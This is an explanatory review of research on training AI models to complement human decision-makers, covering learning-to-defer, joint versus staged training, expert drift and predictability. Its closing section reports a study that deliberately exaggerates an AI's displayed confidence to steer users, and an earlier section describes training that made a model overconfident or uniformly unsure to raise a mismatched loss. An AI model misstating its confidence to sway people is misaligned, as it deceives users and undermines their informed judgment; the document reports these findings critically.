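Statisticians call a substitute loss consistent if minimising it also minimises the original objective, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. But under those conditions the ideal classifier doesn't depend on the person, so specialising can only help because real models are limited. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good results in practice. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) cites recent findings that losses of this type can underfit, meaning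 the network fails to learn patterns it should have picked up.

To make the classifier specialise, Mozannar and Sontag multiply the first term of the loss by a number α on cases the person gets right. Setting α to 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while setting it to 0 trains the network only to defer on those cases, not to predict the right answer.

They compared this with a method that trains a classifier for accuracy, separately trains a second model to predict when the expert is right, and lets whichever party has the higher estimated chance of being right decide. In 200 trials with artificial data, each a random version of the two-group problem with linear models, the α = 0 team was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the comparison method. At α = 0.5 or 1, the team only matched it. In these trials, the extra output therefore did not improve accuracy by itself, and the whole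 advantage came from letting the model neglect the expert's cases.

The advantage was smaller for a deeper network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated expert always recognised some of the classes and guessed on the others. Training with the "defer" output, at α = 0.5 or 1, beat the comparison method by about 1 point on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the gap was much wider, at 70.1% against 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this partly to their method needing one network instead of two, which is unrelated to covering the expert's errors. They had also deliberately weakened the network by making it smaller and leaving out a standard technique for expanding the training data.

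Another test simulated an annotator by drawing labels at random from the roughly fifty that real people had given each photograph. Only 5,000 of the training images had such labels, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict where people would err and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The resulting team was 96.3% accurate, against 95.1% for the comparison method and 95.2% for the simulated annotator alone. The AI decided about half of the images and was right on 99.2% of those.

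### Putting a price on the person's time

Wilder and colleagues train the AI together with a rule for when to consult the person, and apply a penalty *c* to each consultation. If the penalty for a mistake is 1 and *c* is 0.1, consulting the person is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 10 percentage points.

During training, the rule produces a number *q* between 0 and 1 for each case instead of a firm decision to ask. The team's provisional answer is a blend of the two parties' answers, and its loss is

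loss(truth, *q* × person's answer + (1 − *q*) × AI's probabilities) + *c* × *q*.

With *q* at 0.9, if the person says "cancer" and the AI gives cancer a probability of 50%, the blend gives cancer a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. Wilder and colleagues first tried adding the two parties' separate losses, weighted by *q*, but training was often unstable.

Blending also nearly stops the AI's training on cases that the person takes and gets right, while leaving it at full strength on cases the person gets wrong. With the logarithmic loss, the pressure on the AI to raise its probability for the true answer is (1 − *q*) divided by the blend's probability for that answer. If the AI gives the true answer 50% and the rule never asks the person (*q* = 0), the pressure is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If *q* is 0.9 and the person is right, it falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11. If *q* is 0.9 and the person is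 wrong, the blend gives the true answer only 5%, and the pressure is again 2 (0.1 ÷ 0.05).

When the team is in use, the rule is to ask the human if (1 − *q*) times the AI's highest probability is less than *q*. At *q* = 0.4, for instance, this means asking unless the AI's highest probability is at least 67%.

A second version of the method decides whether to ask the person by estimating how much their answer would improve the AI's prediction. One model predicts the truth from the case, another predicts what the person will say, and a third predicts the truth from the case and the person's answer together. If the AI's prediction has a 75% chance of being right now and an expected 90% chance after the person answers, asking gains 15 percentage points, which justifies a penalty of 0.1 (10 percentage points) for asking. Developers can train the three models separately, each to be as accurate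 as possible. Wilder and colleagues instead train them together on the team's loss and regularly recalibrate their probabilities, because the comparison only makes sense if those probabilities are realistic.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested both versions on records of real human answers. The first set came from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers trained their models on 10,000 images and tested them on 4,000. They treated one volunteer's label as the person's answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. They compared joint training with a fixed method, which first trains the model to be accurate on its own and then adds a rule for when to ask a person. They scored each method by total loss, which combines mistakes with a penalty for consulting the person.

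For the value-of-information version, joint training lowered total loss by an average of 39% with single-layer models and about 9% with two-layer models. Wilder and colleagues conclude that joint training helps most when a model has little capacity and can do only some things well. The blended version fits that pattern less neatly, since it gained 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two.

The errors also changed as the theory predicts. On one of the five classes, the jointly trained model made more mistakes than the fixed model when each worked alone, but fewer when each could consult a volunteer. The jointly trained model consulted volunteers on that class only slightly more often, and Wilder and colleagues argue that the increase was too small to explain the gain.

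The second set, CAMELYON16, contains images of lymph node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer, and the task was to detect whether the cancer had spread. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers, and a panel working under realistic time pressure supplied the human answers. Only 127 slides had panel answers. A large image network first marked suspicious areas on each slide, and small networks of one or two layers then used measurements such as the size of the largest one. Joint training applied only to these small networks.

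Wilder and colleagues used only two measurements to isolate a group with 10% of the slides and over 68% of the pathologists' errors. The fixed model had an error rate of 0.29 on this group. Joint training reduced it to zero, but the jointly trained model made more errors on a group of slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. This is the clearest example of an AI learning to cover human errors, although total loss fell by only about 2%. The evidence is thin. A tenth of 127 slides is about 13, so an error rate of 0.29 corresponds to roughly four slides, and Wilder and colleagues found the group by looking for a pattern in the human errors after the fact.

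Two changes to the CAMELYON16 test made joint training more useful. With 50 hidden units in a two-layer network, the blended version had only tied with its fixed counterpart. When Wilder and colleagues cut the network to 20 units, joint training lowered total loss by up to 15%. When they kept the 50 units but counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, it lowered total loss by up to 10%. They explain both results by arguing that the more a model has to trade some mistakes for others, the more it matters that its training takes the team into account. Because there were so few slides, not all the differences between the value-of-information models were statistically significant.

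### Advice that a person can accept or ignore

In both deferral and Wilder and colleagues' method, the system decides when the person gets involved. In Bansal and colleagues' arrangement, the person decides whether to accept the AI's answer or solve the case. Under their payoff (1 for a correct decision, −β for a wrong one, −λ for solving), a rational person compares two expected scores. Let *p* be the AI's stated confidence and *a* the person's own accuracy. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

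*p* − (1 − *p*)β ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ,

which simplifies to

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

The main experiments used *a* = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the simulated person never made a mistake when solving and accepted any recommendation with a confidence of at least 75%. With no human errors to cover, the AI could help only by saving effort. The experiments therefore tested training for teamwork, but not training for complementary skill.

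The training loss is the team's expected utility with the sign reversed. Above the threshold, that utility is (1 + β) times the probability the AI gives to the true answer, minus β. Below it, the utility is what the person earns by solving the case, which is 0.5 points in the main experiments regardless of the AI's output. The AI's errors on cases left to the person therefore don't increase the loss. But a constant utility also has zero gradient, so those cases don't change the network during training. Networks that started from random settings had low confidence on nearly every case and stayed that way, so Bansal and colleagues started from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

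They ran the experiment on six data sets with two kinds of model and compared the results with those from ordinary training for accuracy. Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, while standalone accuracy fell in 11. However, the points the team actually scored also fell in nine of them. These are the results for the linear models on four real data sets and on Moons, a standard artificial one.

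| Data set | Accuracy after ordinary training | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in points scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit risk) | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German (credit risk) | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| MIMIC (deaths in hospital) | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Moons (artificial) | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |

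On FICO, the AI learned to be unsure about every case, so the simulated person solved them all and earned 0.5 points each time. This slightly raised the expected utility from 0.487. But the team had actually been scoring 0.575 points per case with the original model, so training for the team removed the benefit of the AI's advice.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the loss and the real score, a known problem in machine learning. Some of the mismatch follows from the formula. Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence on a batch of cases and is right on 80% of them. Accepting its answers earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per case, which is better than the 0.5 the team gets when the person solves them. But the formula uses the probability the AI gave to the true answer, which is 0.8 when it was right and 0.2 when it was wrong. It therefore scores each right answer as 0.6 and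 each wrong answer as −0.6, for an average of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. Training can raise this average to 0.6 by making the AI overconfident, so that it claims 100% confidence. It can also raise it to 0.5 by making the AI so unsure that the person solves the cases, which lowers the team's real score from 0.6 to 0.5.

To look for better teammates than the most accurate model, Bansal and colleagues reduced each data set to two features and searched linear models for the one that scored the most points on the training data. On new cases, that model beat the most accurate one by 0.034 points on Moons, 0.007 on recidivism and 0.005 on MIMIC, and did slightly worse on the two credit data sets. These results support the paper's claim that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best teammate, but the gains on real data were very small.

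### Larger models and language models

The experiments of 2017 to 2021 mostly used small models, and few researchers have since trained larger ones on a team's results. Much of the work on deferral now leaves the AI unchanged. In the standard problem, as Montreuil and colleagues describe it, the people and models that might answer are all fixed, and training affects only the router that chooses between them. One practical reason to leave the AI unchanged, given in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), is that medical AI models may be proprietary or too expensive to retrain.

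Sun and colleagues also report that most studies of deferral still simulate the human readers. They pooled real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays to form a single expert, then tested deferral with it. Ordinary deferral was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the router could also show the radiologist the AI's output. On two larger collections, where the human readings were real but the AI's answers were simulated, ordinary deferral was more accurate than either the AI or the human readers alone. The small size of the first collection may explain the difference, but the difference is still a reason to be cautious about gains that depend on simulation.

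The closest successor to Bansal and colleagues' experiment is *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026). Amin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise five kinds of everyday object and five breeds of dog. Their simulated person made errors in proportions taken from real annotations, kept their own answer when confident, and otherwise accepted the AI's answer with some probability. The more often the AI disagreed with the person's confident answers, the lower that probability was, because Amin and colleagues expect such disagreement to reduce people's trust in the AI.

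| Training goal | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Cases where the person is unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| The team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |

The simulated person was right 65.1% of the time. Training on the team's result made the AI about 5 points less accurate and the team 1.8 points more accurate. The team was also 1 point more accurate than the most accurate of these AIs working alone. But Amin and colleagues stopped training early, when the AI reached roughly human accuracy, so that the person would still have something to contribute. A developer who trained the network fully might see no such gain. Their preferred system switches between one model that agrees with the person and another that complements them. The person and this system together were right 75.1% of the time. The system alone was right 82.6% of the time, so it did not give up its own accuracy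 to help the team.

Under deferral, the person's answer does not depend on the AI, so a developer can record it once and reuse it throughout training. When a language model writes advice, the person's decision depends on what it wrote, and a recorded answer does not show how they would have responded to different wording. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rewarding the model for what an ideal decision-maker could do with its advice. The method starts with a recommendation from another source and a text that may contain evidence not reflected in it. The model lists the useful findings in the text. A statistical model fitted to past cases estimates how much the best possible decision improves when those findings are added to the recommendation, and the reward is proportional to this improvement. Findings that aren't in the text earn nothing. If the text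 adds nothing useful, the model earns the full reward by listing no findings.

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, in this way and tested it with 232 people. The participants judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority verdict of all annotators. The recommendation was the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. Participants were right 60.9% of the time with the model's findings and 49.8% without them. When they instead saw predictions from a version of the same model trained to predict the majority verdict, they were right only 48.2% of the time, although those predictions were at least as informative in theory. This is rare evidence from real people that training for complementary information can be more useful than training for accuracy. However, the advice also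 differed in form, since the first version gave reasons and the second gave a verdict, and the model had learned to complement the recommendation, not the participants' own judgment.

Other researchers use a second language model as the partner. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a strong "senior" model hands parts of its work to a weaker "junior" one and earns a reward only if the result is correct. This is meant to make the senior model's work easy for a partner to follow and continue, and the authors hope it will carry over to people. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise gives a single reward for an answer that a trainable model and a fixed, weaker one write together. A higher reward could mean that the senior model has learned to correct the junior's errors, or only that the work is being divided in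 a convenient way.

A correction fitted to one person can fail with the next, so *L2CU* (2026) offers a method for classifiers whose users were not in the training data. Its decision model learns which combinations of answers tend to occur when the person and the AI are both wrong, and can sometimes infer the right answer from them. For example, if a user calls an animal a cat and the AI calls it a dog, past cases might show that it is usually a fox.

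## The case for training for accuracy and combining afterwards

A developer can avoid tying the AI to one person's mistakes by training it to be as accurate as possible and afterwards fitting a rule that combines its answers with the person's. This is post hoc combination, which *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid decision systems, calls staged learning and contrasts with joint learning. Supporters of post hoc combination argue that a good enough AI gains nothing from information about its human partner, that human errors change too much to train around, and that people have less to add as models improve.

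### Why the best answer doesn't depend on the person

Take one case under deferral. As before, *η*ᵢ is the probability that answer *i* is right, given everything the AI can see, and *m* is the probability that the person is right. If the AI gives answer *i*, the team errs with probability 1 − *η*ᵢ. If the rule hands the case over, the team errs with probability 1 − *m*, whatever the AI would have answered. The AI's answer therefore matters only on the cases it keeps, and on those the best choice is the answer with the largest *η*ᵢ. The person's skill plays no part in that choice. It affects only the decision to hand over, which reduces errors when *m* is greater than the largest *η*ᵢ. The lowest error the team can reach on the case is

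1 − max(largest *η*ᵢ, *m*).

Mozannar and Sontag proved this for a single expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for several experts, which assigns the case to whoever is most likely to be right.

In the earlier example, where 70% of similar-looking scans showed a malignant tumour, the AI should answer "malignant" whether the radiologist is right on 60% of them or on 80%. Answering "benign" would be right on only 30%, which would hurt the team if the AI kept these scans and make no difference if it handed them over. The same reasoning applies to any hand-over rule that uses only the information available to the AI, even a badly chosen rule. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, the most accurate AI is also the best partner under deferral.

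But the rule compares probabilities, so the AI needs accurate probabilities as well as accurate answers. If it assigned 90% confidence to its answers on those scans, the rule would give it cases that a radiologist with 80% accuracy should decide.

### Where the derivation fails

A model that cannot fit every case has to make some mistakes, and it matters which ones. This is why joint training did better in Mozannar and Sontag's example of two groups and one straight line. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how large the advantage can be. They measured a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that models of its type can label in every possible way. For a straight line dividing points on a plane, the VC dimension is 3.

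They proved that for any type of classifier with VC dimension *d*, some combination of data and expert makes joint training better than staged training by at least 1/(*d* + 1). For the straight line, this minimum gap is 25 percentage points, and for a classifier with a dimension of 999 it is 0.1. They also proved that if the developer chooses the types of model well, the gap is never more than the VC dimension of the hand-over rule divided by that of the classifier. With dimensions of 10 and 1,000, that limit is 1 percentage point.

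These are worst cases for yes-or-no questions, and they assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Charusaie and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same kind of simulated expert that Mozannar and Sontag had used. The advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew. One of the two methods that Wilder and colleagues tested on galaxies showed the same pattern, but the other gained more with a larger network. Even a large model can lack training data, so these results don't prove that accuracy and teamwork never conflict in one.

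More capacity does not help if the team averages its answers with fixed weights. In that case, the best AI output errs in the opposite direction from the person, as the algebra for averaged estimates showed. The derivation also assumes that the person's answer is fixed. If the person reads the AI's advice before deciding, the AI's behaviour affects both their answer and their willingness to listen. An accurate AI whose advice people ignore can be less useful than a slightly less accurate one whose advice they follow.

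### Using what only the person knows

A radiologist may know things that are not on the scan, such as the patient's history. Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert with such information can add something even when the AI has unlimited data and capacity. But benefiting from that information requires a better way of using the radiologist's answer, and making the AI less accurate does not provide one.

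Suppose 100 patients have scans that look the same to the AI, and 70 of them have malignant tumours. The radiologist, who also knows the patients' histories, gives an answer for each patient and marks it as sure or unsure.

| Radiologist's answer | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, sure | 40 | 1 |
| Malignant, unsure | 14 | 4 |
| Benign, unsure | 14 | 7 |
| Benign, sure | 2 | 18 |

The AI alone answers "malignant" every time and is right on 70. The radiologist is right on 79, so deferral also gets 79. A rule that accepts the AI's answer unless the radiologist is sure the tumour is benign gets 86. To find that rule, the team has to combine the AI's 70% with the strength of the radiologist's evidence. If the AI reported 50%, the same calculation would also accept the radiologist's unsure "benign" answers, and the total would fall to 79.

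The case is harder to make when the radiologist uses information the AI lacks to choose which patients to diagnose. Suppose the radiologist recognises 50 of the 70 malignant tumours from the patients' histories and leaves the other 50 patients to the AI. Of those 50, 30 have benign tumours, so the AI should answer "benign". Training on the team's result would teach it to do so, and the team would get 80 patients right instead of 70. The AI would be right on only 30 if tested alone on all 100, so the team does benefit from an AI that is less accurate by itself. But a combining rule can get the same result from the accurate AI by lowering its estimated chance of malignancy from 70% to 40% whenever the radiologist leaves a patient to it.

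*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) develops a rule of this kind for numerical forecasts. Its example is a weather model that tracks changes from day to day but always forecasts too high. Ordinary deferral would either use the model's forecast unchanged or not consult it at all. The paper's system consults the model and corrects its forecast by an amount that depends on how far it differs from the system's own prediction. It learns the correction from the forecasts it has obtained and the outcomes that followed. On four streams of test data, a version with a cubic correction had a lower combined total of errors and consultation fees than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The method requires the true outcome after every decision, which a hospital often cannot get quickly.

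### Joint and staged training on the same data

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) illustrates how joint training can beat a two-stage procedure, but notes that the two can perform about equally if the first stage produces the same AI that joint training would. The question is how often this happens with reasonably capable networks.

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, Montreuil and colleagues compared systems on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For the experts, they used an artificial panel of eight specialists, which they duplicated to make panels of 16 and 32. Each system had a classifier and a component that estimated how likely each expert was to be right. The highest estimate determined who answered. The last column of the table gives the classifier's own accuracy in the experiment with eight experts.

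| Training | Team, 8 experts | Team, 16 experts | Team, 32 experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, in a shared network | 95.93% | 95.85% | 95.85% | 92.00% |
| Together, in separate networks | 95.46% | 95.48% | 95.57% | 91.05% |
| Classifier first, then expert estimates | 95.51% | 95.46% | 95.50% | 91.34% |

Sharing a network between the two components raised team accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points compared with using separate networks. Both systems trained the components together, so the gain came from sharing the network, not from joint training. With separate networks, training the components together instead of one after the other changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, in no consistent direction.

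The shared network's classifier was also the most accurate of the three by itself, so it did not help the team by neglecting the experts' cases. Montreuil and colleagues attribute the gain to the experts' answers helping the network learn better image features. The experiment shows only that joint training has little value in itself if it neither shares features nor lets the AI specialise. It doesn't test training an AI to cover human errors, because the classifier's loss doesn't depend on whether any expert is right.

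Mozannar and Sontag's loss ties the two tasks together with an extra output for "defer", and it did worse when Montreuil and colleagues extended it to a panel. On Fashion-MNIST, its best average was 93.5%, about 2 points below the staged system. On CIFAR-10, with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, its team was right on 71.2% of the images, while a classifier trained without any experts was right on 90.8%. This is partly because every expert who is right adds another term to the loss, which distorts training more as the panel grows, so the results are weaker evidence about a team of one person and one AI.

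Letting an AI neglect the cases left to a person still helps most clearly with linear models, small networks and models whose training stopped early. When a network can learn the whole task, these experiments give a developer little reason to sacrifice its accuracy under deferral.

### Fitting a rule to a finished model

Staged training also works when a developer cannot retrain the model. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) start from a finished model and train only the decision of when to defer. The best rule for a fixed model, which goes back to Chow (1970), is to hand over a case if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least *c*, the penalty for asking.

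Applying the rule requires estimates of the model's and the expert's accuracy on each type of case. The simplest substitute is to hand a case to the expert whenever the model's confidence is low, but Soen and colleagues warn that this can fail if the experts are specialists or the data change. Madras and colleagues' two-threshold method had a similar weakness. A common alternative is to train a second model on joint data to predict when the expert will do better.

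Soen and colleagues compare the two parties in a different way. They give each past case a weight that is large if the model does well on such cases. One version of the weight is proportional to

exp(−expected loss ÷ γ),

where γ controls how strongly the weights favour the easier cases. They compute similar weights for the expert and hand over a case when the model's weight divided by the expert's falls below a threshold. With expected losses of 0.3 for the model and 0.2 for the expert, and γ at 0.1, the ratio is *e*⁻³ ÷ *e*⁻² ≈ 0.37, apart from a constant that is the same for every case. The ratio depends only on the difference between the two expected losses, so this version makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. In practice, they train a small scoring model to estimate a ratio of this kind.

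A clinic that is short of radiologists one week could lower the threshold to send them fewer cases, without retraining anything. In Soen and colleagues' experiments, the method was competitive with existing ones and held up better when they corrupted the data.

Montreuil and colleagues tested deferral to real human answers by keeping an image network fixed and training only its final layers on CIFAR-10H, a data set of human labels for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Because the classifier and the expert estimates used separate final layers, training them together was equivalent to training them separately. The AI alone was right on 89% of the images and the team on 96%. The human labels are right about 95% of the time on average, so the team slightly outperformed a typical person. But the system could choose among 5 to 20 human answers for each image, which is more than most workplaces can offer.

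A rule fitted afterwards can also reduce accuracy. When Montreuil and colleagues classified types of forest with five other models as the experts, their classifier alone was right 94.1% of the time, but the team was right only 93.4% of the time because the rule picked the wrong model too often. Always choosing the right model would have been 9.8 points more accurate than the best single one.

### When the person's errors change

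An AI trained around one person's mistakes can lose its value when someone else takes that person's place. Model A is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, while model B is right on 850 but shares few mistakes with its original partner. If a new colleague is wrong on 200 cases, as the original partner was, and those errors are unrelated to either model's, the colleague would by chance share 20 errors with A and 30 with B. A team that settles a share *q* of its disagreements correctly then gets 720 + 260*q* cases right with A and 680 + 290*q* with B. A is the better partner at every value of *q*, and its oracle ceiling is also higher, at 98% against 97%.

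The same person's errors can change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free examinations they correctly judged normal, was 82.74% early in the morning, 71.70% late in the morning and 81.39% by mid-afternoon. Because it recovered, the radiologists were not simply getting more tired as the day went on. The study found no clear effect on how well they detected cancers. The University of Sydney team that ran the study concluded that time of day may affect how well radiologists recognise normal images, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading mammograms focus on early morning and mid afternoon*.

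A third of the workshop's cases were malignant, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. Studies of actual screening have found smaller changes. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists, who read mammograms in batches. Between the 10th and the 150th examination in a batch, the share of cancers they flagged fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, counting only cancers that at least one of the two readers had flagged. Specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The radiologists therefore missed slightly more cancers but raised fewer false alarms, so the kind of error changed as well as the number. ecancer's *Breast cancer detection rates of mammogram readers don't decline over time* describes a British study with batches of about 35 examinations, in which readers found cancers at a constant rate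 and recalled fewer women towards the end of a batch.

Mou and colleagues propose handling such changes through the hand-over rule. If the task stays the same, so does the best classifier, by the same derivation as before. Only *m*, the expert's probability of being right, varies with time. Their system estimates *m* with a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives the features of the current case and whether the expert was right when the system last consulted them. In use, the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases it hands over.

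They first tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy varied like that of three real annotators from CIFAR-10H. The table shows the team's accuracy.

| How the annotator's accuracy changed | Ordinary deferral | History-aware deferral | Same system without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Dropped briefly, then recovered | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
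| Improved, then declined late | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The system did almost as well without feedback on whether the expert had been right. Most of the gain came from information about the usual course of a session, which the simulated expert repeated every time. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, but even when the expert's performance dropped sharply for a while, it added only about 0.6 points for the first annotator. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' 200 real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

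The three annotators Mou and colleagues chose were unusual. Of the 2,571 people who labelled images for CIFAR-10H, only 18 became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session, and the three came from this group. Half of the 18 had failed the attention checks.

Their medical test simulated a radiologist reading chest X-rays over a working week. They took the pattern of changes in accuracy from a study of how closely trainees' reports matched the final versions, which is not a direct measure of diagnostic accuracy. History-aware deferral raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. AUROC measures how well a system ranks patients with a condition above those without it, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. But when they scaled the simulated radiologist's accuracy to the range of real radiologists, the changes over the week were too small to affect any decision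 to defer, so they exaggerated them, multiplying the swings within each day by six. In a third test, on hate speech with invented patterns of change, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Mou and colleagues show that a hand-over rule can adapt to large changes in a person's reliability. They don't show that ordinary changes at work are large enough to matter, and they don't compare their system with an AI trained to cover human errors. Such an AI could still be useful if the errors it covers are stable. Faint tumours, for instance, are probably hard for most radiologists to see at any hour. Differences between people may be a greater obstacle than changes within a day, because a developer can rarely train a separate model for each member of staff.

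Both approaches need cases that have both the correct answer and the human's answer, but joint training needs more of them. Hospitals may have many scans with a confirmed diagnosis and few with a particular radiologist's independent answer. Staged training can use all the diagnosed scans for the AI and keep the radiologist's answers for the rule, which is usually simpler and needs fewer examples. In Charusaie and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, staged training did better than joint training when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data. It stayed ahead even when they first trained the joint system on the images the expert had not labelled.

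A developer can reduce the shortage by choosing which cases to ask about. Charusaie and colleagues' method considers many possible patterns of human error and asks the person only about cases where those patterns disagree. In theory, reducing the team's error to a tenth then requires only a modest number of extra answers, whereas with randomly chosen cases it can require more than a hundred times as many. The proof assumes that the AI can learn exactly where the person errs from the features it sees, and that the person's pattern of errors doesn't change, both of which are doubtful for a busy radiologist.

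### When the AI leaves little to add

The opportunity, which is the most a team can gain over its AI by choosing between the two answers, equals

the AI's error rate × the share of its errors that the person gets right.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 31.1% of the questions and lay people were right on about 29% of those, so the opportunity was 8.9%. If a better model were wrong on only 5% of the questions and people were still right on 29% of those, the opportunity would be about 1.4%.

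It also becomes harder to make up for the accuracy that a specialised AI gives up. Take an AI that is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, with a partner who is right on 15 of its 50 errors. Suppose training on the team's result corrects 10 of the 35 errors they share but adds 50 new errors on cases the person gets right. The oracle ceiling rises from 965 to 975, but the AI alone now gets only 910 right. To beat the original AI working alone, the team has to choose the person's answer on at least 41 of the 65 cases that only the person gets right, and never overrule the AI when it is right. Each time the team wrongly overrules the AI, it needs one more of those 65 cases.

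This supports training for accuracy, but not combining afterwards. If the opportunity is close to zero, combining the answers with a post hoc rule also gains almost nothing, and the AI might as well work alone. Trials in which the AI alone beat the team are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because a team can also lose by settling its disagreements badly.

Researchers could test the argument by giving successive models and one group of people the same questions. If the argument is right, the opportunity will fall as the models improve. It could instead stay level if better models mainly corrected the errors they share with people and kept making the ones that people easily spot. Outside such a test, people may give better models harder work, so the models' error rate may not fall.

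Private information also limits the argument. Even a very large model will keep making errors that the patient's history would have prevented if it never sees that history. Charusaie and colleagues say of their own theorem that a very flexible classifier may not need to know about the person during training, but the team may still need to hand some cases to the person to reach the lowest error. The person's advantage would disappear only if the AI received the same information and could use it equally well.

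A small opportunity can also contain the most serious cases. In the Dutch screening data, an opportunity of 1% could in principle include every cancer.

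## The case for an AI that people can predict and trust

Most arguments for joint training and for post hoc combination treat the person's behaviour as fixed. But when the AI only gives advice, the person must decide when to follow it, and how well they do this depends partly on the AI. Some researchers therefore argue that an AI should be predictable, even if that makes it less accurate on its own or means it covers fewer of the person's blind spots.

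Suppose an AI is right on 880 of 1,000 scans, and all 120 of its errors are among 150 scans of a type that the radiologist easily recognises. If the radiologist accepts the AI's advice on the other 850 scans, ignores it on those 150 and gets 120 of them right, the team gets 850 + 120 = 970 right. Another AI might be right on 950 scans but make errors that follow no visible pattern. If the radiologist has no way of spotting those errors, the best plan is to accept all the advice, and the team gets only 950 right.

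### Updates, exaggerated confidence and chess

When a developer improves an AI, what a user has learned about where it fails can become outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is reliable and stops checking it. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor is likely to miss them.

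The researchers tested the problem in a game in which hired players sorted boxes with an AI's advice. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average. Players could profit only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85% for some players. Their scores improved if the AI failed only on small blue squares, but if it failed on boxes it used to get right, they did worse than players who still had the old AI, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

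Ordinary retraining often causes this kind of disruption. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became better at ranking patients by risk, but it was right on only 40% of the cases that the old model had got right. They propose adding a penalty to the training loss for errors on cases that the old model got right. A small penalty preserved more of the old model's right answers and reduced accuracy only slightly, while a large one made the new model noticeably worse.

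Another proposal is to misstate the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people two-choice questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcasm and incomes, then showed them advice and let them revise their answers. The advice was more accurate than the participants, but they adjusted their answers only about half the time. The researchers fitted a model to these reactions and used it to choose numbers α and β for a new confidence scale:

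displayed log-odds = α × true log-odds + β.

With both numbers at 1, for instance, advice with 60% confidence would appear as 80%. The recommended answer stays the same. Among new participants in Britain, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities with exaggerated confidence than with honest confidence.

The "AI" in this experiment was an average of earlier participants' answers. It was right on about 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for people without advice, so exaggeration mainly pushed people towards a much more accurate source. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

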